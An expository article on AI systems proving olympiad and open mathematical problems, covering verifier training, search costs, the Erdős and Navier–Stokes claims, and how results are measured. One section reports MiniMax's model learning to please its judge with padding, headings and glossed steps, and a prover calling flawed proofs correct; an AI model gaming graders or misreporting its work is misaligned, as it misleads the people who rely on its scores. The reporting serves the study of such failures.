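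This left a loophole, because a judge that gave a bad proof a 0 got the full reward even if the error it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults an analysis described were real and justified the score. With this addition, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before.

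Next they trained the model that writes proofs. When they simply asked it to prove something and check its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate judge could easily find flaws. So they rewarded honesty as well. Roughly 76% of the reward is for the proof and 24% for the model's assessment of it:

- A right proof that the model recognizes as right earns 1.
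- A right proof that it wrongly calls flawed earns 0.76.
- A wrong proof with an accurate account of the error earns 0.24.
- A wrong proof that the model claims is right earns nothing.

The model does best by finding and repairing its own mistakes before it answers. As it improved, its errors became subtler, and the judge needed harder examples. Mathematicians would have been slow to mark them all, so the team generated many analyses of each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults listed in them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human markers entirely. Its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, though by then the training depended heavily on the judges being sound.

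For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran a search with the finished model. The model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. The program kept the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight analyses from its checks, favoring those that reported faults. The model then wrote a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

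If the revised proofs also got 64 checks each, a full search on one problem would involve about 8,300 proofs and 530,000 checks. At 8,000 tokens per check, the checks alone would use more than four billion tokens. For an easy problem, the search would stop after the first round, with 64 proofs and 4,096 checks.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. It scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best student got 90. DeepSeek's own experts graded the proofs, and the problems had been public for months when the paper came out. On problems it did not fully solve, the system usually identified the faults in its own proofs.

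If the judge accepted correct proofs only 90% of the time, a correct proof would pass all 64 required checks about once in 850 tries. The proofs of the solved problems did pass, so the judge must almost never reject a proof once revisions have addressed the issues it raised.

### When the model learns to please the judge

*MaxProof*, from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes how such training can fail. MiniMax trained an earlier model, M2, against a single judge with a single scoring guide. The training scores kept rising, but according to an independent scorer, the model was increasingly getting high marks for bad proofs. The share of proofs with a high training score and a low independent score rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

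The average length of the proofs also nearly tripled, from 3,500 characters to 10,000. Most now had "Step 1" headings and a section called "Verification". At difficult points, the model would write something like "it can be shown" and move on. At the start of training, about 80% of proofs opened with "To prove" or "To solve", and by the end about 90% opened with "We are given". None of these changes improved the mathematics, but they raised the judge's scores.

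In terms of the formula, training had raised *b*, the share of wrong proofs that the judge accepts. Even if only one wrong proof in a hundred exploits a blind spot in the judge at first, such proofs can become common because training rewards the model for them. Repeating the same check would not have helped, since the judge had these preferences every time.

For its next model, M3, MiniMax used other companies' leading models as judges during training. It first rewrote every proof in a uniform style so that headings and length could not influence the score. Three differently configured judges then scored the proof, some with a marking scheme and some without, and MiniMax used the lowest score as the reward. This rejects more good proofs, which MiniMax considered an acceptable tradeoff. It also slowed training noticeably.

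MaxProof is the search that M3 uses on a new problem. A typical run begins with 32 proofs, each checked four times. In every round, the program selects four promising proofs, and the model writes two new proofs from each, one that repairs the argument and one that starts again in a different direction. The model also sees short summaries of what went wrong in other attempts. The run ends after ten rounds, or sooner if two different proofs pass all their checks, because a single perfect score might be the judge's mistake. The surviving proofs then go through a knockout tournament, with three votes on each pairing.

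Before the tournament, a full run would produce 112 proofs and 448 checks, about a thousandth as many checks as in DeepSeek's largest search. On some problems, one of the first 32 proofs was perfect. On others, the repairs and rewrites raised the best score. The tournament sometimes picked a worse proof than the best one available, so the judging still lost points.

LLM Stats' *IMO 2025* leaderboard lists M3 at 35 of 42 points and marks the result as self-reported. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists it at 36 of 42 on the more recent American national olympiad. Two strong models graded those proofs against a human marking scheme, and the lower of their two scores counted.

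| System | Prover and judge | Search on one problem | 2025 IMO | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | One public model in both roles | Revise until a proof passes five checks; number of restarts not given | 5 of 6 problems | Proofs published for readers to check |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | One trained model in both roles | 64 proofs with 64 checks each, up to 16 rounds | 5 of 6 problems | DeepSeek's experts |
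| MaxProof | M3 in both roles | 32 proofs with 4 checks each, up to 10 rounds | 35 of 42 points | Two models |

All three systems produce many more proofs than they submit and use a model to judge which to keep. OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably did something similar in 2025, given what they said about parallel thinking and grading, but the scale could have been very different.

### Perfect scores in 2026

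A year later, companies claimed full marks on the 2026 IMO, which students sat in Shanghai on July 15 and 16. On July 22 Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0 had solved all six problems. The model is the lightest of a family of three developed by Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote. Huawei announced a perfect score for its Celia system the same day.

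British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the gold threshold as 29 points, six lower than the year before, so four complete solutions and one extra point were enough for gold. The UK team came equal eighth of 117 countries, but its six members earned only 19 of a possible 84 points on Problems 3 and 6. Only seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores.

The evidence for the companies' scores is weaker than the evidence for Google DeepMind's in 2025. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report, says that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the solutions went to the IMO's organizers for grading. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada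 Internațională de Matematică* (2026), from a Romanian newspaper, also says that the organizers graded both systems. But both reports quote only the companies, and neither quotes a confirmation from the organizers like the one Dolinar gave Google DeepMind.

The AFP report also covers a test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and said that all four scored 42. Das concluded that the frontier of AI had "officially moved well past IMO math". According to Jurnalul, the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude. The calculation for a fallible judge applies here too, and the grader of Anthropic's own entry came from the same model family, so it may miss the same errors.

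Even so, scores have risen sharply since MathArena's test in July 2025, when the best public model earned 13 points with 32 tries at each problem. If the graders in Das's test were too generous by a whole problem, the 2026 models would still have scored 35.

The cost may have fallen as well. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a post by the maker of an AI coding assistant, claims a gold-level score on the 2026 problems at that price. The graders worked from anonymous proofs, a marking scheme and reference solutions that included Lean proofs. Cline gave the models no internet access and checked their logs for signs of browsing. Twelve cents buys little search, far less than DeepSeek's half a million checks, so if the claim holds, the trained model must have found good proofs in few attempts. The figure excludes the cost of training. Cline warns that six problems are a small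 sample and that changing the prompt or allowing retries can change the score.

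## Open research problems in 2026: how many attempts the answers took

A mathematician working on an open problem, unlike an olympiad contestant, doesn't know whether the statement is true or whether present methods can settle it, and there is no marking scheme to check an answer against. In 2026 AI companies announced solutions to many open problems, at costs ranging from under $50 of computing to several million dollars. These costs are hard to compare because some cover only the successful run, while others cover everything the developers tried.

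### First Proof

First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, falls between a contest and open research. Researchers contribute questions they have answered in their own work without yet publishing the answers. A proof therefore exists, but no model can have been trained on it.

In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could try any AI system on ten such problems. OpenAI used a model that was still in training. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), researcher James Lee says that an early version solved two problems and later versions solved at least three more. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that looked fruitful, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

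OpenAI's staff checked the proofs themselves and judged at least five of the ten likely to be right. They had thought the same of a proof for problem 2, until the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis convinced them it was wrong. The count of five doesn't give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because OpenAI did not say how many attempts it made or how many versions of the model took part.

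The organizers ran the second round themselves. They gave ten new problems to four publicly available systems, which had to work without human help, and thirty mathematicians refereed the answers (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Each of the 39 submissions went to two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). That makes roughly 80 to 120 referee reports, and testing four new systems would require as many again.

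A system from ETH Zurich did best, solving six of the ten problems. It had ChatGPT write answers and a council of chatbots from three companies vet and improve them. The four systems together solved seven problems, so the other three added only one to ETH's total. Some problems were probably out of reach for all four, since together they should have solved more if their failures were mostly bad luck.

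Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said that on some unsolved problems the systems lacked one unexpected idea that the human proof used, and on others they had the right outline but could not complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Several models solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof of a similar problem, in places copying its phrases line by line without citing it.

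### Unit distances, and ten results for $2,000

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this by finding an infinite family of better arrangements. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

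OpenAI stressed that the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no program around it to search through proof strategies. This description does not include how many times OpenAI ran the model. Epoch AI complains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results.

On August 1 OpenAI released ten more results, from an internal version of its next model, Astra. They include solutions to three Erdős problems and the first proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" would cost about $2,000 in total, or an average of $200 per result, at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already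 on sale.

The $2,000 covers only the search for solutions. People then used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each one into Lean. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether the $2,000 includes failed runs on the same ten problems. It almost certainly excludes runs on other problems that the model failed to solve. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company "did try other major problems without success" and did not spend much on each. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, misread the $2,000 as the price of a single problem, but he noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

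Without the number of attempts, nobody can work out the success rate or the expected cost of a solution. Suppose every attempt costs $200 and a company publishes ten solutions. If it tried ten problems once each, it succeeded every time and paid $200 per solution. If it tried a thousand, it succeeded once in a hundred and paid $20,000 per solution. The published list would be the same either way. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, made the same complaint in a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarize by calling such lists "a numerator without a denominator".

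A list of successes can also include answers that someone else had already found. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Lean proofs of the ten August results rule out errors in the reasoning, but as of August 2 none of the results had been peer reviewed, and mathematicians still had to confirm that each Lean statement matched the open problem.

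### A fixed budget for 68 Erdős problems

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, designed an experiment that also records the failures. Bloom maintains a website that lists Erdős's problems, 652 of which were open in August 2026. He chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the most interesting and difficult. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation in Lean.

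Every model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can run code, use Lean and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. The model can have Lean check as many drafts as its budget allows, so one attempt may contain many trials.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

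OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the program calculated its spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra settled a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it was over the limit. They estimated that the run cost roughly $20,000 and that the expected cost of a solution was roughly $10,000. Those estimates are consistent with every failed attempt stopping at $300. The failures actually cost nearly twice that, so the run probably cost closer to $37,000.

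Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. These are the conjectures it settled, counting every attempt:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
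| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. If Epoch AI had published only the cheapest success on each, the total would have appeared to be $1,586. At Sol's prices that would be between $800 and $900, or about $170 per conjecture, slightly less than the $200 average that OpenAI gave for its ten results. So a list of successes can look very cheap even when the whole experiment cost more than a hundred times as much. This doesn't show that OpenAI spent that much. Its ten problems may have been easier for the model, and Astra's costs in Epoch AI's test also include writing the Lean proofs.

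Problem 1 is an example of what a few hundred dollars bought. In 1931, Erdős asked about sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets known previously, the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by using matrices with special properties to build sets in which this fraction is as small as one likes.

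Astra's success rate varied widely between problems. It succeeded in 14 of roughly 200 completed attempts, or 7%, but ten of those successes were on problems 74 and 126, where it never failed. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that its six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, which would mean it was not just repeating one lucky find. On 56 other conjectures, it made 172 attempts and never succeeded. If each of those attempts had had a 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would have been 97%. Two to five attempts per conjecture are too few to show that Astra could not solve a particular one, but as a group these conjectures were far harder for it than the five it solved.

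These successes are good evidence that Astra can settle some important problems in a few long attempts. It could not pick out those problems beforehand, or at least nobody asked it to. In the benchmark run, Epoch AI paid for 68 attempts, of which two counted.

In an earlier experiment on Erdős problems that also recorded failures, George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Lean and settled nine. Those nine belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom judge that the agent unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. Many of the 353 statements were easier than the 68 that Bloom selected.

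Requiring a Lean proof probably hides some successes. The unit-distance proof is 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof cites a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. At ten tokens a line, that is 12 million tokens, about twice what $300 buys at Astra's prices, so a model that had found this proof would still have failed Epoch AI's test.

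### Four thousand problems and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 6 release came closer to showing how many problems had been attempted. The results came from a newer internal model, which OpenAI began training on August 28. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 groups of related results.

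Dividing the 722 manuscripts by the 4,000 problems gives 18%, which overstates the share of problems solved because a group of manuscripts can include consequences of the main result or second proofs of it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing the 372 groups by 4,000 gives about 9%, which may be too low because one group may answer several of the original problems. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Any errors in the manuscripts would lower both figures.

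OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed problems took as long as the successful ones, the whole evaluation used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. The true figure could be higher, because failed runs often take longer than successful ones. In Epoch AI's test, for example, they ran until the money ran out. The average also doesn't show how much the time varied between problems, and OpenAI did not release the computing time for each one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

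OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The exceptions include a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A developer can send the same prompt to a model a hundred times and keep the best reply, so a result from a single prompt may have taken many tries. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that until people can use the model and replicate the results, they should treat claims about solving problems in one go as "unverified".

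The prompt may also have given the model useful information. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line from it telling the model to resolve the problem even if it is "open". This puts the model in something like the position of an olympiad contestant, who is sure that an answer exists. The model did not find an answer to most of the 4,000 problems.

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean proofs, and OpenAI has warned that others without Lean proofs may also contain errors. Human referees will need a long time to find these errors because there are hundreds of papers on specialized topics.

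Bloom's list provides a partial outside check, because he chose the problems before OpenAI published its answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reported that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems as of October 29, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI's own attempts had already settled five, so the release and everyone else together solved at most 12 of the remaining 63, or 19%. That is a striking rate for problems this hard, especially as Astra had failed on nearly all of them a few weeks earlier.

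### Navier–Stokes: about 10,000 agents for 88 hours

One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth and obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. On September 8 OpenAI claimed that such a flow can develop a singularity. In the company's proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up. The fluid's total energy stays finite.

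OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the effort, which used an early version of the model behind the October release:

1. On September 1, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down.
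2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), and found a singularity there.
3. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a newer version of the model when it became available.
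5. About 88 hours after the start, one group, with roughly 10,000 agents working at the same time, had a proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison calculated that 300 billion would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, or about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The internal model has no public price, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is consistent with the estimate. At the same prices, each of the ten August results would have cost about $400, and Navier–Stokes some 16,000 times as much.

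It isn't clear what would count as an attempt here. The agents in a group exchanged messages, and the groups received each other's ideas, so their work does not amount to 10,000 independent attempts. Counted by problem, the effort solved one of the six open Millennium problems. The 170 billion tokens not used on Navier–Stokes produced the Euler result but no other Millennium solution. OpenAI published these totals but not those for the ten August results.

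One explanation for the price is that the problem was so hard that even a strong model needed a huge search. If so, a model can find proofs for a few hundred dollars only on problems that happen to suit it, and on the rest it has to explore many partial ideas and build on the ones that survive. The route through the Euler equations supports this explanation. AlphaProof also worked on easier variants before it returned to its hardest targets.

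OpenAI may also have run thousands of agents because it was in a hurry. It had heard that others might be ahead, and running that many at once saves days even if most duplicate each other's work. The proof may have needed far fewer than the 130 billion tokens OpenAI used. To find out, someone would have to rerun the model, preferably a version that had never seen the solution, with a tenth or a hundredth of the agents.

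People at OpenAI also contributed by choosing the problems, moving agents between them and deciding when to share ideas. They left the mathematics to the agents, but their decisions determined which trials took place.

The idea of driving a fluid to a singularity with an outside force also predated OpenAI's effort. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced singularities in the Euler equations this way, though with a force less smooth than the prize problem requires. With Fan Zheng, they extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity.

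The rumor OpenAI had heard was about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the pair had found a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, a step toward Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then used the method they were applying to the full problem.

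Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this. He said that the company's model had solved its version of the Euler problem, which has no outside force, by totally different means. Scientific American notes, however, that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. It says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

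The dispute affects what the 88 hours can show about the model, because if an idea from Buckmaster and Alpöge reached the agents, part of the search took place outside OpenAI. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumor was useful. Researchers who believe that others have solved a problem have reason to think it can be solved, which can save them considerable effort in deciding what to try.

OpenAI published a written proof and its Lean version, and said that it does not intend to claim the prize. In the days after the announcement, TechSpot reported that mathematicians outside the company would review the written proof. The preprint that disputes whether the two versions match casts more doubt on the written proof than on the theorem. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the prize problem and Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds even if the written argument has a gap. Reviewers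 would then have to work out from the Lean code why it holds.

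## Do these results show insight or verified search?

People who have followed these systems from AlphaGeometry to Navier–Stokes tend to settle on one of two readings.

The case for insight begins with the 2025 olympiad, where two models wrote complete proofs in prose, within the students' time limit and without a proof checker. There are far too many possible strings of symbols to find such proofs at random, so on this reading the models must have understood something about the problems.

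These results can be read as verified search. Training rewarded the systems for attempts that passed a check. They solve more problems when they get more compute, and they often write many more answers than they submit. On this reading, the verifier takes the place of a mathematician's judgement, and the model only supplies plausible guesses.

All of these premises are at least roughly true, but they prove less than they seem to.

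### Proofs written without a checker

The companies did not disclose how they sampled proofs, which weakens the evidence from 2025. But each model could submit only one proof per problem, and Epoch AI notes that the proofs for the five solved problems had no logical gaps. If a system submitted one of its attempts at random, each attempt would need an 87% chance of being right for the system to have a 50% chance of getting all five right. So either the models rarely went wrong on these problems, or some part of each system could tell good proofs from bad ones.

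A commenter in the online discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* accepted that the model can judge proofs but argued that this ability may be narrow. Because programs such as Lean can check proofs, training may have built something like a proof checker into the model. That would be little evidence that the model can judge its work on real-world tasks, where no such checker exists.

We can't tell from the size of the search space whether these systems have insight. AlphaProof's network proposes six tactics at each step, so a 20-step proof is one path among 6²⁰, or nearly four quadrillion, and proofs written in prose allow many more choices. But none of these systems searches blindly, and their guidance could come from understanding or from habits formed in training.

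### How long a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, who helped mark AlphaProof's 2024 proofs, has suggested a way to measure how much guidance a proof takes. He describes it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper in which nine mathematicians explain and assess OpenAI's proof. In his thought experiment, a friend sends hints to an expert who is stuck, using short codes for common hints and long ones for rare hints. The proof's difficulty is the length of the shortest message that lets the expert finish.

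The expert could also try every possible message without the friend's help. There are 2^*k* messages of *k* bits, so Gowers takes the difficulty to be something like 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time needed to rebuild the proof from the right hints. Search can therefore replace only short hints. If following up a message costs a dollar, trying all the ten-bit messages costs about $1,000, and trying all the forty-bit ones costs about $1 trillion.

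Gowers guesses that a fairly short message could guide an expert to the unit-distance disproof. It would begin with "look for a counterexample", which is a single bit because the alternative is to look for a proof. That bit was more useful than usual, since most people believed the conjecture and Gowers had never thought to try disproving it. The next hint would be to generalize Erdős's square grid. For the hardest step, Gowers asked the number theorist Will Sawin, who suggested trying a sequence of larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes involved small.

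Sawin also explains why people missed this step. The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. Any fixed choice of a richer number system gives Erdős's old bound again, so there is no sign that the choice matters. The bound improves only if the system keeps growing. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using growing systems, but he found them "very scary" to work with and made no progress.

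Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer message because it combined several surprising ideas. He was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture rather than proved it, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim this happened, and he sees no obvious sign in the model's notes that it explores hints less efficiently than people do.

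### Practice, compute and discarded attempts

Students also learn from checked attempts, and people make false starts that nobody sees. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Terence Tao*, Tao retells how Johannes Kepler, long before he found his laws of planetary motion, believed that the five Platonic solids fitted exactly between the orbits of the six known planets. We know about this mistake because Kepler published it, while most mathematicians throw theirs away.

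AlphaProof had far more practice than a human student, though. A student who solved ten problems a day for ten years would get through 36,500, while AlphaProof had 80 million statements to practise on. It took a huge amount of practice to acquire the ability, but that doesn't settle whether the trained network has insight.

Solve rates that rise with compute also fit both insight and search, since people solve more problems when they have more time. The size of the rise is more informative. If each attempt had the same small chance of success on every problem, doubling the attempts would nearly double the solve rate. AlphaProof's solve rate in combinatorics less than doubled over the whole range of compute budgets. The trained network could solve some problems quickly and others hardly at all, which looks more like a person's strengths and weaknesses than like equal odds on every problem.

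It is hard to count the attempts behind a proof. According to Alon and colleagues, OpenAI's model produced the mathematics of the unit-distance proof "in one shot", and people then used Codex to improve the writing. EPRINC (2026), an energy research foundation, says the run took about 32 hours and cost about $1,000. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, read the notes the model wrote as it worked. In most of them, the model was looking for a counterexample. It went quickly through a vast range of ideas from different areas, then worked quite methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial one.

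So this one attempt contained many trials. The model rejected the bad ideas itself, as Poincaré presumably did, whereas AlphaGeometry needs its engine to test every point. When a model drops an idea by itself, no outside check is needed, which matters to anyone who hopes to run fewer experiments.

Users now ask for this kind of internal search. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a later proof for which the prompt included instructions to divide the work among as many as 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

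The table puts the main systems side by side. "Undisclosed" means that the developer has not published the figure.

| System | Verifier | Training | Test-time compute | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Rule engine | 100 million synthetic proofs, which took over 800 processor-years to make | Up to 16 rounds of search | Up to about 230,000 added points |
| AlphaProof | Lean | 80 million statements; by a rough estimate, tens of thousands of TPU-days or more | Two to three days at the 2024 IMO; up to 500 TPU-days in tests | Up to millions of problem variants |
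| OpenAI's 2025 IMO model | Undisclosed; former medalists graded the final proofs | Undisclosed | 4.5 hours per session; amount of parallel work undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 IMO | Undisclosed; IMO coordinators graded the final proofs | Undisclosed | 4.5 hours per session; amount of parallel work undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Its own trained judge | Judge trained on proofs of 17,503 contest problems | Up to 16 rounds | Up to about 8,300 proofs |
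| OpenAI's unit-distance model | Mathematicians | Undisclosed | About 32 hours and $1,000, by EPRINC's figures | One successful run; other runs undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra on 68 Erdős conjectures | Lean | Undisclosed | Nominal limit of $300 | One in the main run, up to six later |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Lean | Undisclosed | 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours | About 10,000 agents in the successful group |

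We lack nearly all the figures that could show whether the two 2025 gold medals reflect insight or verified search, so other kinds of tests are needed.

### Altered problems and new problems

One such test changes a familiar problem slightly. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a model that remembers an answer will keep giving it after an edit that changes the problem's meaning, and may have trouble with a paraphrase that preserves the meaning. For example, a model reciting a proof of the 1964 triangle inequality would also "prove" the false version with < in place of ≤.

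*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on well-known riddles and logic puzzles, and on versions with the conditions edited to make them almost trivial. The best models were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the edited versions, often because they reasoned about the puzzle they remembered. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the edited versions. These models are at least a year old, and riddles are very different from olympiad proofs.

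Other researchers test models on inverted problems. If the original problem is to find how many pens are in 12 boxes of 8, the inverted problem is to find how many boxes of 8 are needed for 96 pens. *ReverseMath* (2026) generates such problems automatically, and a program can check the replies because the original problem supplies the answer. However, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing a problem's numbers also changes its mathematical constraints. An edited problem may therefore be harder than the original, so a lower score need not mean that the model had memorized the original.

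These tests distinguish reasoning from memory but not insight from search, because a system that writes thousands of candidate proofs and keeps the ones Lean verifies would also do well on edited problems. A tester would also have to compare the system's score when it gets one answer and no checker with its score when it gets a hundred answers and a checker. A large gain would suggest that the system relies on search.

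Testing a model on problems written after its training gives stronger protection against memorized answers, and open problems are stronger still because nobody had solved them. But the training data can still contain the method. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks the notes on the unit-distance problem probably show the model using published work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on infinite towers of number systems. Human mathematicians also use the literature, though they would normally cite it.

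### Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad

Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, proposed looking at which kinds of problem the systems solve. He argued in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), published before the contest, that hard olympiad problems need abstraction (deriving general truths), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (many steps). AlphaProof had shown depth in 2024 by working through a long list of cases. It had failed on both combinatorics problems, which offer little standard theory to apply and no obvious way to reach a solution through long, routine work. Burnham had also given the snail problem to o4-mini-high 100 times, and it never solved it. He reported on his blog, Lemmata, that he had asked the same model for 300 likely answers and the right number wasn't among them.

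Burnham put the chance that a language model would produce a creative solution, or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, at 5%. Both companies' models then solved Problem 3, but he still concluded that they had shown nothing new, because the problem was unusually easy for its place on the paper. It can be solved by plugging prime numbers into the given condition and following the consequences. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and that of Problem 6 at 50, a rating he had given only two other IMO problems since 2000. On Problem 1, the models used paragraphs of algebra to remove a line from a triangle of points, a step that takes one sentence in Chen's solution.

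No system found even the right answer to Problem 6. The problem, as given in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025), is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed without overlaps on a 2025 × 2025 grid of squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

The natural first try leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills the rest with strips, which takes 4,048 tiles. On a 4 × 4 grid the same plan takes six. But five are enough, as this arrangement shows, with a letter for each tile and a dot for each uncovered square:

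```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

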